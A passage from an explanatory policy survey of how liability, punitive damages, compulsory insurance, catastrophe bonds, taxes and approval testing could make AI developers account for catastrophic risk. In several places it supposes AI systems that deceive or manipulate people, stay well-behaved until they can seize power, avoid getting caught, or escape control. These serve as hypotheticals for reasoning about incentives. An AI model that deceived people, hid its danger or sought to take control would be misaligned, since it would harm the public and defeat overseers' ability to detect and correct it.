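Now suppose the system can cause two kinds of accident, each with a 1 percent chance and a cost of $50 million. One is deceiving people, which is closely related to the catastrophic risk (EP is 1), and the other is an arithmetic mistake, which is much less related (EP is 0.2). The formula sets damages at about $8.3 billion for the deception and $1.7 billion for the mistake. The developer still pays $100 million on average, but it now gains more from preventing deception than from preventing arithmetic mistakes.

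Weil's numerical example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* leaves out the probability of the accident itself. In the example, the AI system that manipulates people into joining a clinical trial injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 of harm to each. It also had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each victim $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That covers the whole risk only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was 10 percent, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million, and the awards should total $20 billion. The formula gives the right answer if CT is the harm a developer could have expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the awards too small.

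### Whether small accidents would come first

Weil admits that his proposal works badly if developers don't expect small accidents before a catastrophe. An AI system that behaved well until it was able to seize power might never give anyone a reason to sue. Filan worries that punitive damages would do least to restrain the most capable systems, which could avoid getting caught.

Weil replies that a dangerous system might still reveal itself early. It might pursue only a narrow goal, like finishing the clinical trial, and do nothing to avoid being caught afterwards. Or it might try to take control and fail, harming some people along the way. The prospect of paying damages can influence developers even if no such accident happens, as long as they think one is likely enough to be worth preventing. Weil accepts that governments may need other policies for disasters that would come without warning.

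The larger the disaster and the less the developer can pay, the more common the accidents must be. In the example, accidents are 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, so the punitive damages are $10 billion, a thousandth of $10 trillion. If accidents were only 10 times as likely, the damages would have to be $1 trillion. Anthropic had about $237 billion in cash after its share sale, so it could pay only if accidents were at least 42 times as likely as the catastrophe. For the death of all Americans, which the earlier calculation valued at $3,400 trillion, accidents would have to be about 14,000 times as likely. The proposal therefore suits disasters that resemble common accidents.

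Developers might also prevent the accidents without removing the danger behind them. For example, they could train a system not to lie to trial volunteers but leave it willing to deceive people when more was at stake. The formula partly prevents developers from gaining by this. If a developer halves the chance of an accident but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages for each accident double to $20 billion, so the developer still pays $100 million on average. The formula fails if the developer eliminates the accidents, or makes them so rare that the award grows larger than it could pay.

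Developers could also avoid paying by hiding accidents. A developer that would owe $10 billion in punitive damages over a $50 million accident has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the proposal would work better alongside laws that protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. Developers might skip tests that could produce evidence against them. Weil would base the estimate of the risk on both what a developer knew and what it reasonably should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence.

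### Asking juries to estimate tiny probabilities

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.001 percent or, say, 0.0001 percent, and choosing the lower figure would cut the punitive damages from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil suggests breaking the problem into parts. Specialists could test whether a system was capable of causing a particular disaster, and how likely it would be to do so if it were. Multiplying a 1 percent chance that it was capable by a 0.1 percent chance that it would then act gives a 0.001 percent chance of that disaster. Adding the chances for several such scenarios gives a minimum for the total risk, since the specialists will have missed some.

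The estimate must describe the risk when the developer trained or deployed the system. An accident makes the system look more dangerous, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw the system. Weil wants juries to use the accident as a guide to which dangers to investigate, without raising their estimate just because something went wrong. People find this hard, so juries may well overstate risks that looked small at the time.

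Weil thinks rough estimates are good enough if they are not biased in one direction. A developer that expects to pay the right amount on average has the right incentive, even if individual juries are far off. This argument is weaker for very large awards, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns, so the highest awards would not make up for the lowest. He also points out that regulators must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, to decide how strict their rules should be. That is a fair reply, although a regulator can sometimes require an obviously useful precaution without quantifying the risk.

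### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The Supreme Court also limits their size under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $10 billion award in the example and the awards in Weil's clinical trial are 200 times the compensation. A punitive award of nine times the compensation for the $50 million accident would be $450 million, or 4.5 percent of what the developer should pay.

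Weil notes that some precedents support larger multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everyone killed in a catastrophe.

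Weil thinks judges are unlikely to make such a large change, so he suggests legislation. A law could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and warn developers in advance of what they might owe. The Supreme Court would still have to find the awards constitutional. This may be the most serious practical obstacle to his proposal, because a court that cut the damages to a small multiple of the compensatory award would remove most of the developers' incentive to reduce the risk.

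### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman instead proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers would cover any damages that the responsible developer could not pay. He takes the idea from American state funds in which insurers pay the claims of a member that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

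Suppose a developer causes $1 trillion of harm and can pay only $200 billion. A rival with a 30 percent share of the remaining $800 billion would owe $240 billion. If that rival shared a technique that cut the developer's chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it would save $240 million on average. Today, sharing the technique would mainly help a competitor. Friedman therefore expects developers to share safety tools, agree on common practices and pay for outside audits of one another.

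Shared liability could make developers careless if they expected rivals to pay for their mistakes. Under Friedman's simplest safeguard, rivals would owe nothing until the responsible developer had run out of money. That developer would then be as careful as it is now, since it would lose everything with or without shared liability. Any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals.

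Developers that monitor one another could also collude to fix prices or keep out competitors. They would all owe money if one of them lost in court, so they would have a reason to help an accused developer defeat its victims. Friedman wants a law to exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules, but Senator Josh Hawley firmly opposes any such exemption for AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

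Shared liability may also be unfair to careful developers, who would pay for disasters they did not cause and might have warned against. Charging riskier companies more would help, but charges based on computing power or revenue would reflect a company's size more than its caution, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

The regime would also raise less money than it might appear. Five developers with $200 billion each could together pay $1 trillion, about 6 percent of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster. The disaster would probably damage the whole industry's finances, leaving them with less to pay. And as Friedman acknowledges, none of them would owe anything unless a court first held the responsible developer liable.

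### Dean Ball's case for contracts

The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks Americans already rely too much on lawsuits. He argues that AI companies and their customers should mostly settle responsibility for harm by contract, because they know their own business better than a judge or jury does. A hospital that buys an AI system could demand a guarantee, or accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. Ball also fears that lawyers would extend a rule written for catastrophes to ordinary business mistakes.

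He doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies much safer, and some evidence from medicine supports him. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), compared patients in the US military's health system who could sue over negligent treatment with patients who could not. They found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5 percent less on patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. But the threat of a lawsuit might do more to change an AI developer's behavior, because doctors already see the people they might hurt and their profession has had centuries to develop standards of care.

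Contracts work best for harm to customers, because bystanders are not parties to them. A hospital might insist on safeguards that also protect its neighbours, but it has little financial reason to pay for them unless the neighbours can sue. Ball accepts that contracts do not address catastrophic harm, so his argument is stronger against broad liability for everyday mistakes than against Weil's proposal.

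As a compromise, Ball has suggested protecting developers from lawsuits if they follow industry standards. American courts already treat such standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs did not carry radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. If following the standards were a complete defence, developers could limit their liability by writing weak standards.

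### Proposals in Congress

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the CLAIM Act. The bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a broader plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

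Two days later, after Anthropic had reported a breach, the Trump administration's new AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It did not say what would happen to developers that didn't comply. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to enforce these demands.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill on hacking. It would make a developer civilly and criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Murphy wants executives to face prison, which could deter them even when the company could never pay for the damage.

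Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March 2026 goes further, and would let victims sue developers under strict liability as well as negligence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If a system's design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to show that a better design existed. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which is nearly the opposite of what Ball recommends.

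EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats began preparing bills on company liability, independent testing and consumer protection after winning both houses of Congress in November. They take control in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bills, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. His officials support liability but have praised the existing law, which these bills would change, so their support might not make a compromise easier.

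## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop

A developer that could never pay for a disaster has too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for some of the risk in advance, through premiums.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets sells a system that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. The developer can lose only its assets, so the risk costs it an average of $10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk for $50 million a year would save the developer only $5 million, so it wouldn't buy the measure. If the law required insurance for the full $20 billion, a break-even insurer would charge $200 million a year, or $100 million with the measure in place. The measure would then save the developer $100 million a year in premiums, which is more than the $50 million it costs.

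This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the measure. If it can't, taking the measure doesn't lower the premium. This problem, called moral hazard, leaves the developer with even less incentive than the $5 million it had without insurance. Insurers fight moral hazard by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss and refusing to cover those who skip precautions. Some cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login.

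### When insurance has made industries safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout draws on studies of other industries to work out when insurers reduce harm. He expects them to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt bystanders rather than customers, because customers already punish companies whose products injure them. It also helps if an insurer specialises in one industry and covers a few big companies, since it can study each of them closely. Mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, have the best record of reducing harm.

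Trout's main example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its premiums partly on the findings. The plant owners' mutual insurer covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one company did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, forcing out the chief executive and chief operating officer. He also cites evidence that insurance has reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

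Insurance fails when helping customers avoid lawsuits is cheaper than helping them avoid accidents. Insurers of American employers have mostly coached them on avoiding discrimination lawsuits, and cyber insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches. Hiding evidence helps most under negligence rules, where victims must prove carelessness, so Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability. Insurers also did badly with asbestos, because workers exposed in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when it was too late for higher premiums to prevent the exposure.

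Even the nuclear record is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the Three Mile Island plant when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979, and nobody knows how many other accidents the insurer had prevented. Trout relies mostly on economic theory and does not estimate how much safer insurance would make AI.

### Whether a $20 billion claim would bankrupt a developer

Trout had expected the main reason for compulsory insurance to be that developers could not pay claims. To check, he asked whether a $20 billion claim, about the most that any company can insure, would bankrupt them. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had given them more money.

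Anthropic now has about $237 billion in cash after its share sale and could pay a $20 billion claim with 8 percent of it. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover that amount, but a catastrophe could cost far more. In a $16 trillion disaster, the policy would raise the amount Anthropic could pay only from $237 billion to $257 billion.

He concludes that insurance would help mainly by correcting other problems: the race between developers, overconfident founders, and safety research that each company leaves to its rivals. He recommends a law that requires insurance only from the few developers at the frontier and only for catastrophic harm. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive, an insurer owned by its only customer, because it would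 not assess the risk independently.

Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. He thinks they would probably refuse to sell cover above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't.

At a premium of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Even a perfect safety record could save the company no more than that, so the premium alone would rarely change a decision about a major release. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because the developer could not legally operate uninsured. But the insurer's own interest in safety would be limited, because it would lose no more than $2 billion however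 bad a disaster became. If the insurer were a mutual, the developers who owned it might also all prefer lenient rules. The nuclear industry polices itself too, but under a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence.

### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

No insurer was selling cover on that scale in 2026. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), offered at most $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A single lawsuit can seek more than that. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI search summary described a nonexistent state lawsuit against it, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

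The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told reporters the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, are among the start-ups trying to provide more. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it. Hindustan Times reports that developers buy even small policies partly to show regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March.

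Three other insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. AI Central reports that WR Berkley's wording would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely contain it. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

In January, Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes some claims for defamation and copyright. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for advertising injury. Many policies still don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that these policies account for more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurance covers, so insurers and policyholders could easily dispute what is covered after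 an accident.

In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) argues that exclusions could push companies to adopt safety standards so that insurers will cover them again. She points out that multi-factor authentication became common after cyber insurers grew nervous in the 2010s. An exclusion also means that a company must pay for any harm it is liable for with its own money, which gives a wealthy company more reason to be careful. A poorer one might go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing. Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, so they would influence frontier developers mainly by making their customers more demanding.

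David Sacks suggested another way for insurers to influence developers. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies are supposed to report safety problems internally. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Sacks, an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny executives cover for personal liability. This might make executives act on warnings, but it could also lead them to discourage staff from writing warnings down.

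### Thousands of claims at once

Insurers normally rely on claims being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million AI accident. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is less than 1 in 500, so the insurer is fairly safe if it can pay $200 million.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that would hit them all together. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion, so it needs 50 times as much money to back its policies. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central, but he was concerned about a failure in a widely used model that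 would set off thousands of claims at once.

Insuring developers directly doesn't avoid this problem, because there are too few of them for their combined premiums to cover a disaster at one. The small number does make it easier for an insurer to inspect them all.

Anthropic's prospectus says that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe, CBS News reports. American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, and they need it to back every other policy they have sold. A $16 trillion disaster would cost nearly 15 times that surplus.

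Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout finds that they can price rare events fairly well if they have thought about them beforehand. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 in reasonable shape, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not realised that a pandemic could affect them and suffered heavy losses. Many people have described possible AI disasters, which gives insurers some scenarios to plan around. But life insurers could also study past epidemics, while AI insurers have no past catastrophes to study and would be covering systems that change every few months.

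### How the Price-Anderson Act covers nuclear accidents

American insurers were similarly unwilling to cover nuclear reactors in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available, which was $60 million. The government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with a pool funded by the industry.

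The law now provides money in layers. These amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which last raised them in 2023 and 2024:

- Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of about 95 reactors each owe up to $158 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year. This adds about $15 billion.
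- Above that total, the industry owes nothing more, apart from a possible 5 percent surcharge. Congress has promised to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate victims, which could mean using taxpayers' money.

As under the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident. The operator also loses most of its legal defences, and victims no longer have to prove carelessness, but only if the regulator declares a serious release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The regulator decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American commercial plant, was not one. Private insurance covered the claims from that accident, and the industry pool has never had to pay.

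The pool resembles Friedman's shared residual liability, but Trout notes that it wasn't enough to make operators police one another. The operators created an effective industry body only after Three Mile Island, several years after Congress set up the pool. Trout suspects that people respond more to premiums they pay every year than to a bill that may never come.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion. Compensation, decontamination and waste storage made up nearly $120 billion of that, almost eight times the $15 billion or so that the American system would provide. Defenders reply that a single operator would go bankrupt long before it had paid $15 billion, so the law makes the industry pay more than it otherwise would. The cap is still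 a subsidy compared with full payment, though the law as a whole may not be one compared with ordinary bankruptcy.

Economists disagree about how large the subsidy is. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely the worst accidents are, which is also the main uncertainty about AI.

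### Trout's two proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout recommends a similar law for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful, and insurance would be compulsory. Making one party responsible would reduce litigation and stop several companies from using up scarce insurance on the same risk. But a company that removed a model's safeguards and caused a disaster might owe nothing.

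Trout would set the limit on liability well above what a developer could pay, so that the law increased what the developer could lose. His figure of $200 billion probably met that condition for start-ups in 2024. That is now less than Anthropic's cash, so the limit would reduce what Anthropic could lose. A law based on this proposal would need a limit that rose with developers' wealth.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme for disasters too large to insure. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it used and the risk it created. If a run added a 0.01 percent chance of a $16 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1.6 billion. A developer that halved the risk would save $800 million. Since the government would collect the fee before any harm occurred, the developer couldn't escape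 it by going bankrupt later.

The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say, and they earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 20 percent of the group will call a system dangerous and 40 percent do, those who called it dangerous earn more. People tend to think their own view is more common than others realise, so they expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

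A developer could still gain by understating its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answer when calculating its fee. The developer might then exaggerate its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Even if everyone answered honestly, the fee would reflect any mistake that most experts shared.

Trout would spend some of the money on safety research through quadratic funding, which favours projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is calculated by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. Matching contributions this way rewards research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has enough reason to fund.

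Nuclear operators once paid the government fees for its promise to cover accidents. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one with a plant of the same size. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw.

### A backstop without a fee

Some people in the industry have called for the government to cover AI companies' liability above some level, according to Hindustan Times. This would cover harm to outsiders, unlike the loan guarantee that OpenAI's finance chief suggested in 2025. The backstop could ensure that victims received compensation, but it would reduce developers' incentive to be careful. If taxpayers paid for all liability above $20 billion, Anthropic could keep more than $200 billion of cash that victims might otherwise claim.

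Under the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack and charges them only afterwards, at a flat rate. Trout credits the programme with getting more companies to buy private terrorism cover, but he also cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other rich countries did.

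Refusing to set up a backstop doesn't eliminate the problem, because a government would find it hard to abandon victims after a disaster, and developers know this. Trout argues that if taxpayers will probably pay anyway, the government should charge for the risk in advance.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put, say, $500 million into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, and they would get their money back when the bond ended. If a disaster met the conditions in the contract, some or all of the $500 million would help pay for the damage instead.

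Those conditions, called the trigger, could take several forms. A court award identifies who is responsible but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources without permission, allows a quick payout, but the amount may not match the actual harm. A trigger based on total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about blame, but careful developers would then share the cost of others' failures. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, by setting money aside after a measurable event and paying it out once a court has ruled.

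The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They would want that back, plus four to six times that amount for taking on a poorly understood risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of coverage. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only about 0.03 percent of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster.

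The bonds might do more for safety than for compensation. Developers would have to publish information about their risks, and those with better scores on an independent safety index would pay a lower rate. The savings would be tiny at first. If five developers split $500 million of bonds equally, cutting the rate from 14 to 10 percent would save each one $4 million a year.

The price would also give the public a new estimate of the danger from people with money at stake, but it would be hard to interpret. A return of 12 percent could mean that investors expect to lose 2 percent a year and want six times that, or expect to lose 4 percent and want three times that. AI Frontiers says that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they distrusted the trigger, or because the bonds would lose their value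 just as a disaster made their AI shares crash.

### Why the price would leave out extinction

Suppose a system has a 2 percent chance each year of triggering a bond and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Investors would want compensation only for the 2 percent, because if everyone died, they would be no worse off than if they had kept their money in a bank. An insurer would also leave extinction out of its premium, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

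Trout and AI Frontiers both expect that preventing smaller disasters would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible for precautions such as secure containment. But, like Weil's punitive damages, insurance would do little about a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. The insurer could charge less for that system after each year without a claim, and it would give no discount for a precaution that helped only against a takeover.

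A government could include extinction in its fee. At the earlier value of $3,400 trillion for all American lives, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $3.4 billion to the cost of a training run. But Trout acknowledges that governments could not be held to account after extinction either. An insurer that charges too little for hurricanes eventually loses money and has to raise its prices, but a government would never face losses that forced it to correct a low fee for extinction.

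## Taxes and rules that apply before any harm

Lawsuits can begin only after someone has been hurt, which is too late if the disaster bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. A government can act earlier, by taxing the risk a developer creates or by requiring particular precautions. This avoids the need to collect money after a disaster, but the government has to know much more about the danger beforehand.

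### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. He suggested that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

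Developers know their own systems better than officials do, which is usually a reason to favour lawsuits over regulation. A developer that expects to pay for harm can choose precautions that officials have never heard of. The advantage of lawsuits is smaller for catastrophic AI risk, because developers don't know the probability of a disaster either. Officials could also require them to hand over much of what they do know, such as test results.

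Rules that apply before any harm are favoured over lawsuits afterwards because developers may be unable to pay for the damage or may escape being sued. Anthropic's cash would cover only 1.5 percent of a $16 trillion disaster. If victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to a developer and winning, even a developer that could pay in full would take only half of the harm into account.

Lawsuits under a negligence rule cost less to run than regulation, but for frontier AI the saving may be small compared with the expected harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that courts examine a company's behaviour only after harm occurs, while regulators normally examine it whether or not harm occurs. If an examination costs $10 million and one release in 1,000 causes harm, courts would spend an average of $10,000 per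 release, while a regulator that examined every release would spend $10 million on each. Because few companies train frontier models, a regulator might have only 50 releases a year to examine, at a total cost of $500 million. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $16 trillion disaster from just one of those releases is an expected loss of $16 billion.

A government can also combine liability with safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither is always better and that combining them generally helps. Suppose a developer could lose $1 trillion in a $16 trillion disaster, and a $50 million security measure would cut the chance of that disaster by 1 in 100,000. The measure is worth $160 million to society but only $10 million to the developer, which will buy it only if a rule requires it. The developer's engineers also know of a $200 million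 measure, unknown to the regulator, that would cut the chance by 1 in 2,000. No rule requires this second measure, but the threat of damages is enough to make the developer buy it, because it would reduce the developer's expected losses by $500 million.

Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* about products such as self-driving cars, which can cause both ordinary accidents and disasters too large for the company to pay for. Making companies pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy and lead to the right amount of research on general product safety. But liability cannot produce the right amount of research aimed only at the extreme risk, and rules that limit this risk can do better. For example, a carmaker saves money whenever better sensors prevent a crash, but a defence against someone hijacking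 every car at once mostly prevents losses the carmaker could never pay.

### Putting a price on the risk

A Pigouvian tax on an AI model would equal the probability of catastrophe that the model adds, multiplied by the loss to other people that its developer could not compensate. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $16 trillion disaster, and its developer could pay victims $1 trillion. The remaining loss is $15 trillion, so the tax would be $3 billion. Trout's proposed fee on training runs works similarly.

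The tax is easy to calculate from the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can yet measure that probability. If estimates ranged from one in a million to 1 percent, the tax would range from $15 million to $150 billion. The lower figure would barely affect Anthropic, while the higher is more than twice its annualized third-quarter revenue.

A government could tax harm after it happens instead of forecasting it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) shows that such a tax works if developers can pay in full and agree with everyone else about the risk. Under limited liability, the tax fails for the same reason that damages do.

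A tax collected in advance avoids the problem of limited liability, but it requires the government to find out what each developer believes about the risk. In the model, the developer suffers from the harm along with everyone else, so a worried developer already holds back and needs a smaller tax. Every developer therefore has a reason to claim to be worried. For example, a chief executive might lower the company's tax by publicly putting the risk at 20 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that these taxes are too complex to use in practice.

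A government might tax computing power instead of risk, because computing power is much easier to measure. This would discourage very large training runs, but it would have the same flaw as the old fees on nuclear plants, which did not depend on how carefully the plants were run. A developer that used extra computing power to make its model safer would pay more tax.

The tax would also become outdated quickly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year. Taken literally, that means developers could train an equally capable model with a fifth of the computing power after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. The tax on an equally dangerous model would fall from $3 billion to $120 million in those two years unless the government kept raising the rate. Ball adds that many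 thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed the first reasoning models, which developers made by further training existing models to solve problems.

### Testing before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues instead favour combining testing with approval. The developer releases its system to a small group, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow release to everyone else.

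Suppose a system would bring $10 billion of benefits and has a 30 percent chance of doing $40 billion of harm. The expected harm is $12 billion, which exceeds the benefits, so without a test the regulator should refuse it. A perfect test would let the regulator approve the system in the 70 percent of cases where it is harmless, for an average gain of $7 billion. If the test missed half of the dangerous systems, the gain would fall to $2.5 billion.

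The larger the possible disaster, the better the test must be. If the possible harm were $400 billion, the regulator should refuse even a system that passed, unless the test caught more than 94 percent of dangerous systems. No such test exists for a system that behaves well until it can take control. The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw a system after the trial, which may be impossible if the system has escaped or been stolen.

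Even with reliable tests, the policy isn't ideal, because developers still choose how innovative a system to build. In the model, more innovative systems have more uncertain effects, and a developer may choose a level of innovation that isn't best for society.

### How fast to let AI spread

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for starting slowly assumes that some industries that adopt a dangerous technology will be unable to give it up, and that people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and expect any such disaster to take ten years to arrive on average. After ten years without one, they would put the chance at about 8 percent.

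Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies can adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The wrong industries may also adopt it first. Suppose AI would earn social media companies $10 billion while doing $50 billion of expected damage to other people, and would earn accountants $6 billion while doing $1 billion of damage. A uniform charge would have to exceed $10 billion to stop the social media companies, which would stop the accountants too. Separate taxes of $50 billion and $1 billion would stop only the social media companies, whose expected damage exceeds their earnings. If the government can't set separate taxes, a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries may still help.

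In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms become visible only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 10 in each if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should use AI only if the chance of harm were below 10 percent. If people could learn from using it and then stop, the limit would rise to 17.4 percent. If they could never stop, they should adopt it fully only below 5.5 percent. (The formula Gans prints for the reversible case has a minus sign where his own steps lead to a plus, which the 17.4 percent uses.)

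Gans is mostly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which people may notice early and correct. His argument does little to justify risking extinction, because there might be no clear evidence of the danger until the disaster happens.

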